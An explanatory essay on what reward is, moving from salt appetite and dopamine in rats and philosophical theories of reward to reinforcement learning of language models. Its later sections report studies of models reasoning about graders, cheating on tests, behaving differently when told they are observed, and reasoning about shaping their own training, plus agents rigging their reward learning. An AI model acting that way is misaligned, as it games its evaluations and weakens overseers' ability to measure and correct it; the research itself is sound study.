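Digestion takes time, but food is rewarding as soon as an animal tastes it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore replace the true effect of a meal, $K_t$, with an estimate based on taste and smell, $\hat{K}_t$. This estimate explains the result of an older experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Those that got the water by mouth learned to peck, but those that got it directly into the stomach didn't.

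An animal's estimate of how well a substance will correct a shortage can be wrong. Rats that are short of sodium and have never had lithium chloride drink it as readily as table salt because the two taste alike, but only table salt corrects the shortage. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this behavior in simulated rats by giving them the same initial estimate for both salts.

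The body can later correct the quick estimate of reward that taste provides. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* describes mice that learned to prefer one of two fluids only because it rehydrated them better. They didn't learn this preference when researchers silenced certain dopamine neurons after the mice had drunk. Some dopamine neurons also responded to rehydration itself, tens of minutes after drinking.

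### Rats that suddenly want salt

Laboratory rats normally never run short of salt, so an experimenter can test the theory by creating a need that a rat has never had before. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall just before very salty water (9% sodium chloride) flowed into their mouths. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

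After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The next day, they showed them the levers without giving them salt. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day, while their interest in the other two levers didn't increase. When the rats later tasted the salt, they showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as before. Once their sodium was back to normal, they partly lost interest in the lever.

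The basic Q-learning rule can't explain this. It would have stored a negative value for the lever, and that value could improve only after the rat had tasted salt and liked it. Homeostatic reward can explain it if the rat remembers what the lever predicts and works out how good that would be for its body now. Robinson and Berridge prefer a model in which the body's state adds to a cue's learned value when the animal meets the cue again. Adding matters because multiplying a negative value by a larger factor would only make it more negative.

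The experiment shows that the state of the body can reverse an animal's response to a cue, but it measured approach to the cue, not the reward signal. Robinson and Berridge also cite earlier studies in which sodium-deprived rats did not repeat actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. The sudden change may therefore depend on a distinctive cue that the animal can approach.

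### What dopamine recordings add

Dopamine recordings come closer to measuring the reward signal, because dopamine activity resembles the prediction error $\delta$, which includes the reward $R$. If the same unexpected taste produces a different dopamine response when the body is in a different state, the reward has most likely changed.

Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, measured rapid dopamine release in rats while varying their sodium levels. The response to the taste of salt changed as soon as the rats were short of sodium, and this required no experience. The response to a cue for salt developed only after extensive experience of salt at times when salt was good for the rats. Once learned, this response depended on their current state.

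This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the rats that ran to the lever at first sight. Robinson and Berridge found much higher activity in the brain's reward areas, including the one that contains dopamine neurons, when other sodium-deprived rats saw the lever. But they measured a protein that builds up slowly in active cells, which can't reveal a brief burst of dopamine. Either the procedures differed in some important way, or an animal can suddenly want something before its fast dopamine signals have come to predict it.

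Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, showed that the dopamine response can change sign within the same animal. They gave mice single drops of water or salt water while the mice were short of water, then short of salt, then short of water again. When the mice were thirsty, dopamine rose after water, but after strong salt water it rose briefly and then fell below its normal level. When they were short of salt, dopamine rose after salt water and fell after water. A homeostatic model with two variables, water and sodium, reproduced the pattern, though not the exact sizes of the responses.

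Two other studies show how closely the dopamine signal follows a particular need. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of one food. Dopamine release then fell for that food, and it rose for sugar water if the rats had filled up on their ordinary food. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, gave salt to sodium-deprived rats until they had had enough. The dopamine response dropped sharply only after the rats had received about as much sodium as they would typically have lost, and just before their behavior changed.

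The signal depends on what the brain registers about the body, which can differ from the body's real condition. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught 11 mice that one tone meant food and another meant water. The peak dopamine response, in standard deviations above normal activity, was 7.58 for the food tone and 4.62 for the water tone in hungry mice, and 4.41 for food and 8.40 for water in thirsty mice. When the researchers used a drug to switch on hunger neurons in mice that had eaten as much as they liked, the response to the food tone became larger than in truly hungry mice, while the response to the water tone didn't increase. Five of these well-fed mice completed 65% of the food trials correctly with the drug, compared with 22% without it.

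Strong evidence shows that bodily state affects dopamine, but dopamine may not measure only reward. In the experiments by Ozawa and colleagues, mice with larger dopamine responses also licked more, so some of the signal may reflect how vigorously they drank. *Phasic stimulation of midbrain dopamine neuron activity reduces salt consumption* reports that exciting dopamine neurons made mice eat less salt, which is hard to explain if more dopamine means more reward.

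### Who fixed the set points?

These experiments show what information the reward signal depends on, but they reveal much less about who or what fixed the reward function. The researchers changed the rats' sodium levels, or the brain's hunger signals, but not the set points. The theorem doesn't help either, because its proof works for any set point. According to Keramati and Gutkin, no animal can recover from a body temperature above 45°C, but an agent with a set point of 46°C would seek that temperature just as efficiently.

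Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points, along with $n$ and $m$, as products of evolution. This is plausible for temperature and sodium, but they assumed it rather than tested it. Other researchers doubt that the body stores set points. They think a stable body weight is just the level at which opposing processes balance, much as a lake settles at the level where inflow equals outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that a drive function can still be defined with its lowest point at that level. The mathematics then still works, but a set point in the formula needn't correspond to anything the animal represents.

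Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn new set points, such as desired levels of financial security, professional status and moral worth, and try to keep these in balance with hunger and thirst. If so, evolution fixed only some of the set points used to calculate a person's reward. Juechems and Summerfield also doubt that all of a person's internal state can count as the agent's environment. Hunger may be as external to the learner as an apple is, but the moral convictions that make a hamburger unappealing to a vegetarian are harder to see that way.

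### Rewards without a need

The theory has most trouble with rewards that meet no bodily need. Rich food is a familiar example, since people and animals keep eating it after they have had enough. Keramati and Gutkin handle this with an extra term:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t) + T$$

$T$ is a bonus for tastiness that doesn't depend on need. In the quadratic case, it has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$. If the meal of 3 also has a bonus of 12, the agent behaves as if its set point were 12 instead of 10. At level 9, the tasty meal is worth 9, while the plain meal was worth −3.

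The simulated agents then overeat, as animals do. But the term describes overeating more than it explains it, and a theory that can add a bonus wherever need fails to predict behavior is hard to refute. Keramati and Gutkin have a better explanation for saccharin, which has no calories. They propose that its sweetness makes the brain overestimate $\hat{K}_t$. Even salt appetite doesn't stop exactly at the set point. According to the review *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, rats in a common type of depletion experiment consume more salt than they need.

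Curiosity is a bigger gap in the theory. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards with a regulatory system behind them, which leaves out novelty and social company. One could invent a variable for "information" and give it a set point, but no blood test can measure its level. The theory would then no longer define reward by something observable other than what the animal seeks, which is its main advantage over older theories.

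The rats that worked for electrical stimulation of the brain are a different kind of exception. The current adds nothing to the body's stores, so $K_t$ is 0 and the formula gives a reward of 0. Presumably the stimulation acts at a later stage than the comparison with the body's needs. If so, the formula may still describe how the brain normally produces the reward signal, but not everything that can produce it. An agent that could directly reset its own needs would raise a similar problem.

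### Active inference

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, explains behavior without using reward. In this theory, an organism has a model of the world and its own body that assigns a probability to each state the organism might be in. The organism acts to avoid improbable, or "surprising", states. On this account, a rat eats because its model predicts that it will be well fed, and eating makes the prediction come true.

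The surprise of a bodily state is $-\ln p(H)$, where $p(H)$ is its probability in the model. Keramati and Gutkin connect the two theories by supposing that

$$p(H) \propto e^{-D(H)}$$

Surprise then equals drive plus a constant, and the constant disappears when we compare two states:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = \ln \frac{p(H_{t+1})}{p(H_t)}$$

In the quadratic example, the reward of 27 for eating at level 4 means that level 7 is about 530 billion times as probable as level 4 under the model. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* similarly links surprise to a different model of how hunger affects choice.

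The theories still differ in substance. Keramati and Gutkin's agent can stabilize its body only by calculating rewards and learning from them, whereas an active inference agent uses approximate probabilistic reasoning and needs no reward signal. An active inference agent also usually favors plans that reduce its uncertainty, so the theory accounts for curiosity, which homeostatic reward does not. However, Juechems and Summerfield wrote in 2019 that agents built only to gain information or reduce surprise had not yet shown complex behavior in environments like the natural world.

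Critics reply that the preferences in the model serve as a reward function. If avoiding surprise were enough, an animal could sit in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens. Proponents usually answer that the animal would get hungry there, and that hunger is surprising because the animal's model assigns it a low probability. But this answer depends on the probabilities in the model, since a model that assigned starvation a high probability would lead the animal to starve.

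Learning makes the reply stronger. A rat that has gone hungry for a month has plenty of evidence that it is usually hungry. If it revised $p(H)$ to fit this evidence, hunger would stop being surprising and the rat would stop looking for food. For the theory to work, some of the model's "predictions" must therefore stay fixed regardless of experience. Sutton and Barto would count anything fixed in this way as outside the agent, while in active inference it is part of the agent's model.

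## Is reward what an agent aims at, or only the signal that trains it?

Reinforcement learning uses reward in two ways. The Q-learning rule uses the reward $R$ to correct the agent's estimates, and the definition of the return treats the same $R$ as the quantity the agent tries to maximize over time. De Font-Reaulx calls the difficulty of finding anything in the human mind that plays both roles "the puzzle of reward". A training signal has to be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce, but a target has to be something a person could plausibly spend a life pursuing. The taste of sugar, for example, is simple enough to be a training signal but is a poor candidate for a lifelong goal.

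The rat in the maze gets the cheese and the reward signal together, so its behavior doesn't show which one it is seeking. To find out, an experimenter would have to offer cheese that produces no signal, or the signal without any cheese.

The training signal and the target can also be in different places. The rat's training signal comes from its critic, which is inside its body but outside its learning agent, while its target may be the cheese at the end of a corridor. Similarly, a pilot who flies by the altimeter uses a reading inside the cockpit to control something outside it. Singh and colleagues' conclusion that all of an animal's reward signals are internal therefore settles where the training signal arises, but not whether the animal is pursuing anything inside itself.

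### Nativism

De Font-Reaulx uses "nativism" for the view that human reward is a signal that certain stimuli trigger innately. The standard examples are high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Other things, such as a $20 bill, become valuable by predicting these. Many neuroscientists take this view for granted, and it fits temporal-difference learning very well because the algorithm needs a simple number with a stable meaning, which an innate response to sugar provides.

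Nativism is plausible as an account of what trains people. It is less plausible as an account of what they aim at, because it makes science, love and greatness mere means of setting off innate signals. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about psychological hedonism, the doctrine that people ultimately want only their own pleasure. A nativist can add more innate rewards, and Harlow's puzzle-solving monkeys are a good reason to include curiosity. A mathematician would then be working for a curiosity signal instead of for food. This answers only part of the complaint, because most mathematicians want their proofs to be correct, and a false proof could produce just as much of the signal if they never discovered the error.

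The other objection is that if the signal itself is the target, the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces it. De Font-Reaulx points out that people regard behavior of this kind, such as compulsive doomscrolling, as a problem, and that they can resist it when they reflect. A signal that trains an animal to press a lever will do so whether or not the animal wants the signal, so the animals that worked for electrical brain stimulation are weaker evidence for nativism than they seem.

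Neither objection depends on reward signals feeling good. In the dissertation *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx argues that the evidence makes it implausible that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signals.

### The goal-based view

Animals in nature aren't given a score. An animal experiences the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace through its ordinary senses, and has to work out for itself how good these things are. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox". To resolve it, they apply the idea of homeostatic reward to the goals that people acquire, so that reward is progress towards a goal. For a climber trying to reach a summit four camps above, reaching the next camp gives a reward of 1. If a storm is coming and the climber wants to get back down, climbing to the same camp gives −1.

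De Font-Reaulx also attributes the goal-based view to Molinaro and Collins (2023), and describes it as the view that reward is the satisfaction of acquired desires or goals, which can be as sophisticated as wanting one's children to flourish. The view is attractive partly because it matches how people normally explain each other's behavior. Juechems and Summerfield give the example of a student who decides to become a lawyer. Law school requires good exam results, so the student studies, which affects whether to go out with friends. A student who instead searched for the most rewarding future would have to compare impossibly many futures.

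There is some evidence that people work towards targets instead of maximizing a quantity. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home after earning a fixed amount, even when customers were plentiful. Drivers who wanted as much money as possible for their time would work longest on the best days.

Juechems and Summerfield also describe a brain-imaging experiment in which people collected lions and elephants for a virtual zoo. Payment depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. People's choices depended about equally on the animals on offer and on the current imbalance. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how much a choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. The brain data fit the goal-based view, but the choices are weaker evidence, because someone who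 cared only about money would also have balanced the zoo.

The view's main problem is a regress. If a goal determines what is rewarding, something else has to explain how people get their goals. Learning is the natural explanation, but in reinforcement learning, learning requires a target, which is what the goal was meant to provide. Juechems and Summerfield admit that their argument "becomes circular" here and that they don't know how people compute goals. They suggest three possible sources:

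- Simple needs may give rise to more complex goals as means of meeting them. This avoids the regress, but it makes the complex goals instrumental again, which was the complaint against nativism.
- Friends and advertisers may suggest goals. This leaves unexplained why people adopt some suggestions and ignore others.
- The choice may be partly arbitrary. A process can give someone a goal without having a target of its own, so the regress could end here, but it would then be partly luck that people's goals do them any good.

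Ainslie (2024) argues that natural selection is too slow to set behavioral goals directly, so goals must be based on patterns of reward. This again puts reward before goals, although Ainslie also thinks the reward process is more flexible than most researchers recognize.

De Font-Reaulx adds that sophisticated goals are poorly suited to the simple job of a training signal. Someone who wants to prove a famous conjecture may work for decades without succeeding, while the brain responds to calories at every meal. Rewarding progress helps, because progress can happen every day, but then something has to judge how close a proof is to being finished, which is much harder than detecting sugar.

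### Evidentialism

De Font-Reaulx proposed a way to separate the two roles in a talk at the First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium in May 2026. On this view, which de Font-Reaulx calls evidentialism, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity called *basic value*. The mind tries to estimate this quantity and to obtain as much of it as possible. Similarly, in vision, the brain uses the signal that light produces in the retina to estimate how far away an object is, rather than to estimate something about the retina itself.

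In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines the basic value $u_\theta(s, a, s')$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in $s'$. The agent never observes $\theta$. After each step it gets an observation, $o_{t+1}$, which may be a reward signal, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

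- $b_t(\theta)$ is the probability that the agent currently gives to a hypothesis about basic value.
- $P(o_{t+1} \mid \ldots, \theta)$ is how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true.
- The symbol $\propto$ means that the agent rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a rat finds an unfamiliar kind of berry. The berries might be good, with a basic value of 1, or bad, with a basic value of −1, and the rat initially treats both as equally likely. Good berries taste sweet 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. If the first berry is sweet, the rat's probability that the berries are good rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and their expected basic value rises from 0 to $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$.

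Now suppose that an electrode in the rat's brain produces the sweet sensation every time, and the rat knows this. The sensation is equally likely whether the berries are good or bad, so the estimate stays at 0. De Font-Reaulx answers the self-stimulation objection this way. An artificial reward signal is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. A rat that didn't know about the electrode would still be fooled.

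Evidentialism also avoids the regress, because the target never changes. Someone who comes to love mathematics has revised an estimate of its value rather than acquired a new ultimate goal. Estimates can change without any reward signal. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a person wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less.

Brains may not do Bayesian calculations, so it matters that ordinary temporal-difference learning can work too. The agent simply uses the observation $o_{t+1}$ where it would normally use the reward $R_{t+1}$. If $\theta^*$ is the true value of $\theta$, a sufficient condition for the estimates to converge on the right values is

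$$\mathbb{E}[o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The signal has to equal basic value on average, but it can be too high or too low on a given day because the errors cancel out over many experiences. The result also assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state, which no real animal could do.

De Font-Reaulx illustrates failure with an agent for which healthy eating has basic value but sugar produces the signal. Suppose vegetable soup has a basic value of 1 and cake −1, but the signal is 0.2 for soup and 1 for cake. If nothing else follows either meal, the agent's estimates settle at 0.2 and 1. It confidently prefers the cake, and further meals reinforce this mistake.

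An agent can choose well without meeting this condition. If every signal were too high by 2 in a task that never ended, all the estimates would be too high by $2/(1-\gamma)$, and the agent would still rank its options correctly. Sugar causes trouble because it makes the agent overrate cake and underrate soup.

A Bayesian agent could correct for sugar if it knew that sweetness was a poor guide to health, but it would need a source for that knowledge. Reading "600 calories" counts against a donut only for someone who already believes that a lot of calories is bad. The rule linking observations to basic value therefore fills much of the role that the reward function has in the standard theory. De Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned people to interpret their signals in ways that lead them towards what is good for them.

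The notion of basic value is the weakest part of the theory. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, which is to regulate motivation in proportion to its size, and says that this doesn't require any objective values to exist. For example, Kurt pursues holiness, and an observer can explain everything he does by how holy he thinks each option is, even if nothing is holy. That may be right as psychology, but the convergence result requires a $\theta^*$ for Kurt's estimates to converge on. If nothing is holy, there is no $\theta^*$, and no signal can mislead him about it. The sugar example involves a mistake only because it stipulates that health is what matters.

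On the question of location, the three views differ more about the target than about the training signal:

| View | Training signal | Where it arises | Target | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nativism | An innate signal | In the body, outside the learning agent | The same signal | In the body |
| Goal-based view | Progress towards a goal | In the mind that holds the goal | The goal | Often in the outside world |
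| Evidentialism | An innate signal | In the body, outside the learning agent | Basic value | Independent of the person, as the mind represents it |

In *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx uses "externalism" for the idea that people don't determine how valuable an option is any more than they determine how much it weighs. So a person's reward signals can be entirely internal even if the person treats the target of those signals as external.

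### One training step of a language model

The two roles are easier to separate in a language model, because its developers can inspect the whole training process. Suppose a company is using reinforcement learning to improve a model's programming. A single step might go like this:

1. The training program gives the model a task, such as writing a function that sorts a list.
2. The model writes an answer piece by piece. Its weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network, determine how likely each piece is.
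3. A grader scores the answer. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the code, or another language model.
4. The training algorithm uses the score to change the weights.
5. The training program moves on to the next task.

In the simplest version, the change in step 4 is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

- $w$ stands for the weights, and $\alpha$ is the step size.
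- $R$ is the grader's score.
- $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to task $s$.
- The gradient, $\nabla_w$, is the direction of change in the weights that makes this answer more likely.

For example, a model might have only two possible answers, with one adjustable number for each, and start out equally likely to give either. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the model gives the first answer and scores 1, the probability of that answer rises from 0.5 to about 0.73. If the score is 0, the probability stays at 0.5.

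The score affects how far the weights move, which slightly changes how the language model behaves the next time, but $\pi_w$ doesn't take the score as an input. Legg and Hutter's agent receives its reward as part of every percept, whereas the language model normally isn't given its score.

Reward is therefore external to the trained policy and internal to the larger training system, which includes the grader, the training algorithm and the weights. This is true even when a company scores a model by the model's own confidence, although the policy then supplies the information for the score. The grader has much the same position as the critic in Barto's organism diagram, but an animal keeps its critic for life. After training, a company can release a language model without the grader, and the model will still answer questions while receiving no reward.

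Reward no longer trains a released model whose weights are fixed. The model could still aim at reward, if training has led it to try to do whatever it thinks a grader would reward.

### Turner's argument

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning generally wouldn't produce systems that aim at reward, though many people had assumed it would. His argument concerned methods like the one above, in which the score directly makes the network more or less likely to repeat what it has just done.

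Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The robot's network is processing information about trash when the person presses the button, so each press strengthens its tendency to notice trash and pick it up. Later, the robot learns what the button does. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would be trained to press it again and would then put less trash in the can. A robot that cares about trash therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks this is also why most people don't seek out direct stimulation of their reward systems. They have learned to care about other things, such as their dogs, and can foresee that the stimulation would make them lose interest in those things.

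A common counterargument is that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for going to red objects. Natural selection favored reproductive success but didn't produce animals that think about reproductive success. Similarly, in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, the search selected the agents' reward functions for fitness, but the agents never saw their fitness.

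Proofs that some algorithms learn to maximize reward also don't settle whether agents aim at it, because they assume that the agent tries every action repeatedly, which for a person would eventually include taking every addictive drug.

The "anything that accompanies reward" argument is strongest when reward and success always coincide, but real graders make mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 100 programming tasks have faulty tests, which reject correct answers but accept a certain wrong one. A model that tries to do the tasks properly passes 90, while a model that tries to pass the tests can pass all 100, so training favors the second model. If the tests were perfect, both models would score 100 and training would favor neither.

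Whether an agent aims at reward also depends on the learning method. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern objected to Turner's argument, saying that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is aiming at predicted reward by design. Q-learning is a less clear case. It estimates the future reward of actions such as turning left, but the rat can use those estimates without having any concept of reward.

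Turner also argued that an agent would develop other aims before it learned what reward was. That may be true of babies and simple robots. But a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so its reasoning may involve reward from the start, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner now accepts this, though he still thinks reinforcement learning won't normally produce systems whose main aim is the reward signal. He distinguishes that aim from finding loopholes in a task, which language models often do.

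### Models that reason about their graders

Recent models sometimes reason about how someone will score their work. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog. They define "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario a model has been given. They studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points ("checkpoints") during a phase of training that focused on capabilities, before any safety training.

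Over this phase, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in general increased in both alignment and capability tests. In one scenario, where the model had to decide whether to falsify a log, it speculated that the scoring might check for particular keywords. Metagaming became more common in this scenario even though the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

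In the log scenario, later training reduced metagaming from 54.9% of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the log scenario had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing that reasoning down. In ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic and about 0.01% of conversations in a sample from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent.

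A model's statements about reward are hard to interpret. "This will get a high reward" might express an aim, or it might just mean that an answer is good. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether their behavior changed too. Højmark and Scheurer work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and they did the study with OpenAI.

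The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The opposite preferences mattered because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that its developers like the same thing.

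Both copies then did a programming task in which they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. These are the rates at which they broke it:

| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, whichever way round the preferences were. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader's preference more strongly, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. They also compared an openly available OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift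 in favor of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target for each model.

These results count against the idea that reward only builds habits. The documents gave the models no reward for breaking promises, yet the late checkpoint's behavior shifted by 78 points when its belief about what the grader rewards changed. But the results don't show that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks a grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, and the researchers limit their conclusions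 to the kinds of tasks they tested.

A model can also take grading into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues report that the AI company Anthropic looked for signs of this in its models' internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.8, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the task didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward during training, which is good evidence that the representation was helping the model score well.

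In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 dropped only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They also concern being observed more than reward, since the added line didn't mention a score.

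In all of these cases the grader remained outside the model, which is consistent with the textbook's rule. That rule is about what an agent can control, and a model can have beliefs about a grader it can't control. For a model like the late o3 checkpoint, the grader is partly an object in the world, like the cheese in the maze, and the model's beliefs about it can be wrong.

### GLM-5.3 and reasoning about training

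A model can also reason about reward as something that will change it. Højmark and Newman's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally considered that its outputs might become training data. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts from Apollo Research's standard tests. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers weren't trying to elicit such reasoning. They describe it as occasional, so its frequency can't be compared with the percentages for o3.

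Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". It differs from seeking a grader's approval because the model reasons about reward as a training signal instead of treating it as a target. The robot in Turner's 2022 thought experiment reasons the same way when it leaves the button alone because pressing it would change how the robot acts in future.

In the examples from GLM-5.3, the model seemed to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use similar reasoning to behave well during training, so that training doesn't change those goals, and then pursue them after release. From reading many transcripts, they guess that the habit of reasoning this way grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, though they haven't observed the model's training.

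Reward is less purely external for a model that reasons like this, because the training algorithm can strengthen only what the model does. A model that chooses its actions with training in mind therefore has some influence over what it becomes. In Apollo's tests, however, nobody was training GLM-5.3, so the model was sometimes adjusting its behavior to a weight update that wasn't going to happen.

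## What happens when an agent can influence its own reward?

An agent that can influence its own reward tends to make the reward easier to earn, which makes the reward a worse guide to how well the agent is doing in the world. In the extreme case, the agent writes its own reward, and every action is as good as any other. Many agents have only partial control. They may choose who teaches them their goal, change the internal state that their reward depends on, earn reward for their own confidence, or pick their own goals. Whether they still learn anything useful depends on what keeps the reward linked to the world.

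### Choosing the teacher

People often can't write down exactly what they want from an agent, so they let it learn its reward function from them, for example by asking questions. Engineers usually finish this stage before the agent starts acting on the result. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that keep learning their reward function while they act on it.

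Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and takes the first answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child gets a reward function worth 10. If it is "doctor", the reward function is worth only 1, because becoming a doctor is harder. A child who wants as much reward as possible, and already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, will ask the mother. The child learns nothing by asking, but the answer determines which reward function applies.

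In general, the value of a policy for such an agent is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

- $h$ is a history, meaning everything the agent does and observes.
- $P(h \mid \pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to that history.
- $P(R \mid h)$ is the probability, according to the learning process, that $R$ is the right reward function after that history.
- $R(h)$ is the total reward that $R$ gives for the history.

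The policy therefore affects both how much reward each function gives and which function counts. Armstrong and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong:

- A learning process is *riggable* if the average reward function that the agent can expect to end up with, $\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$, depends on its policy.
- A learning process is *influenceable* unless the environment alone settles the right reward function, so that the agent only finds out which environment it is in. In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies $P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$, where $\mu$ is a possible environment.

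Every riggable process is influenceable, but some influenceable processes aren't riggable. The child's rule of accepting the first answer can fall into any of three categories, depending on what the parents are likely to say:

| What the child expects | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, and either answer is equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | No | Yes |
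| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Yes | Yes |

A process that is influenceable but not riggable can still lead to very bad behavior. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to get a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards, so that it gets one if its opponent wins instead. The chance of ending up with the reward for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process isn't riggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent will swap the rewards and lose on purpose.

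Riggable processes can also make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet whichever career is right, the child would have been better off by 1 asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never involves this kind of loss.

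They also trained Q-learning agents on a small grid with the father one square away, the mother two squares away, money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each move cost 0.1. One agent used the child's rule. The other was a *counterfactual* agent, for which the right reward function was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The rewards in this table count the mother's answer as correct:

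| What the parents will say | Agent with the child's rule | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money: 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 on average | Asks the mother: 5.0 on average |

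In the second row, the agent with the child's rule knows that either parent would say doctor. But until it asks, it gives each reward function half weight, so the money still looks worth 5. It avoids asking, even though it already knows what the answer would be, because hearing the answer would lower its reward.

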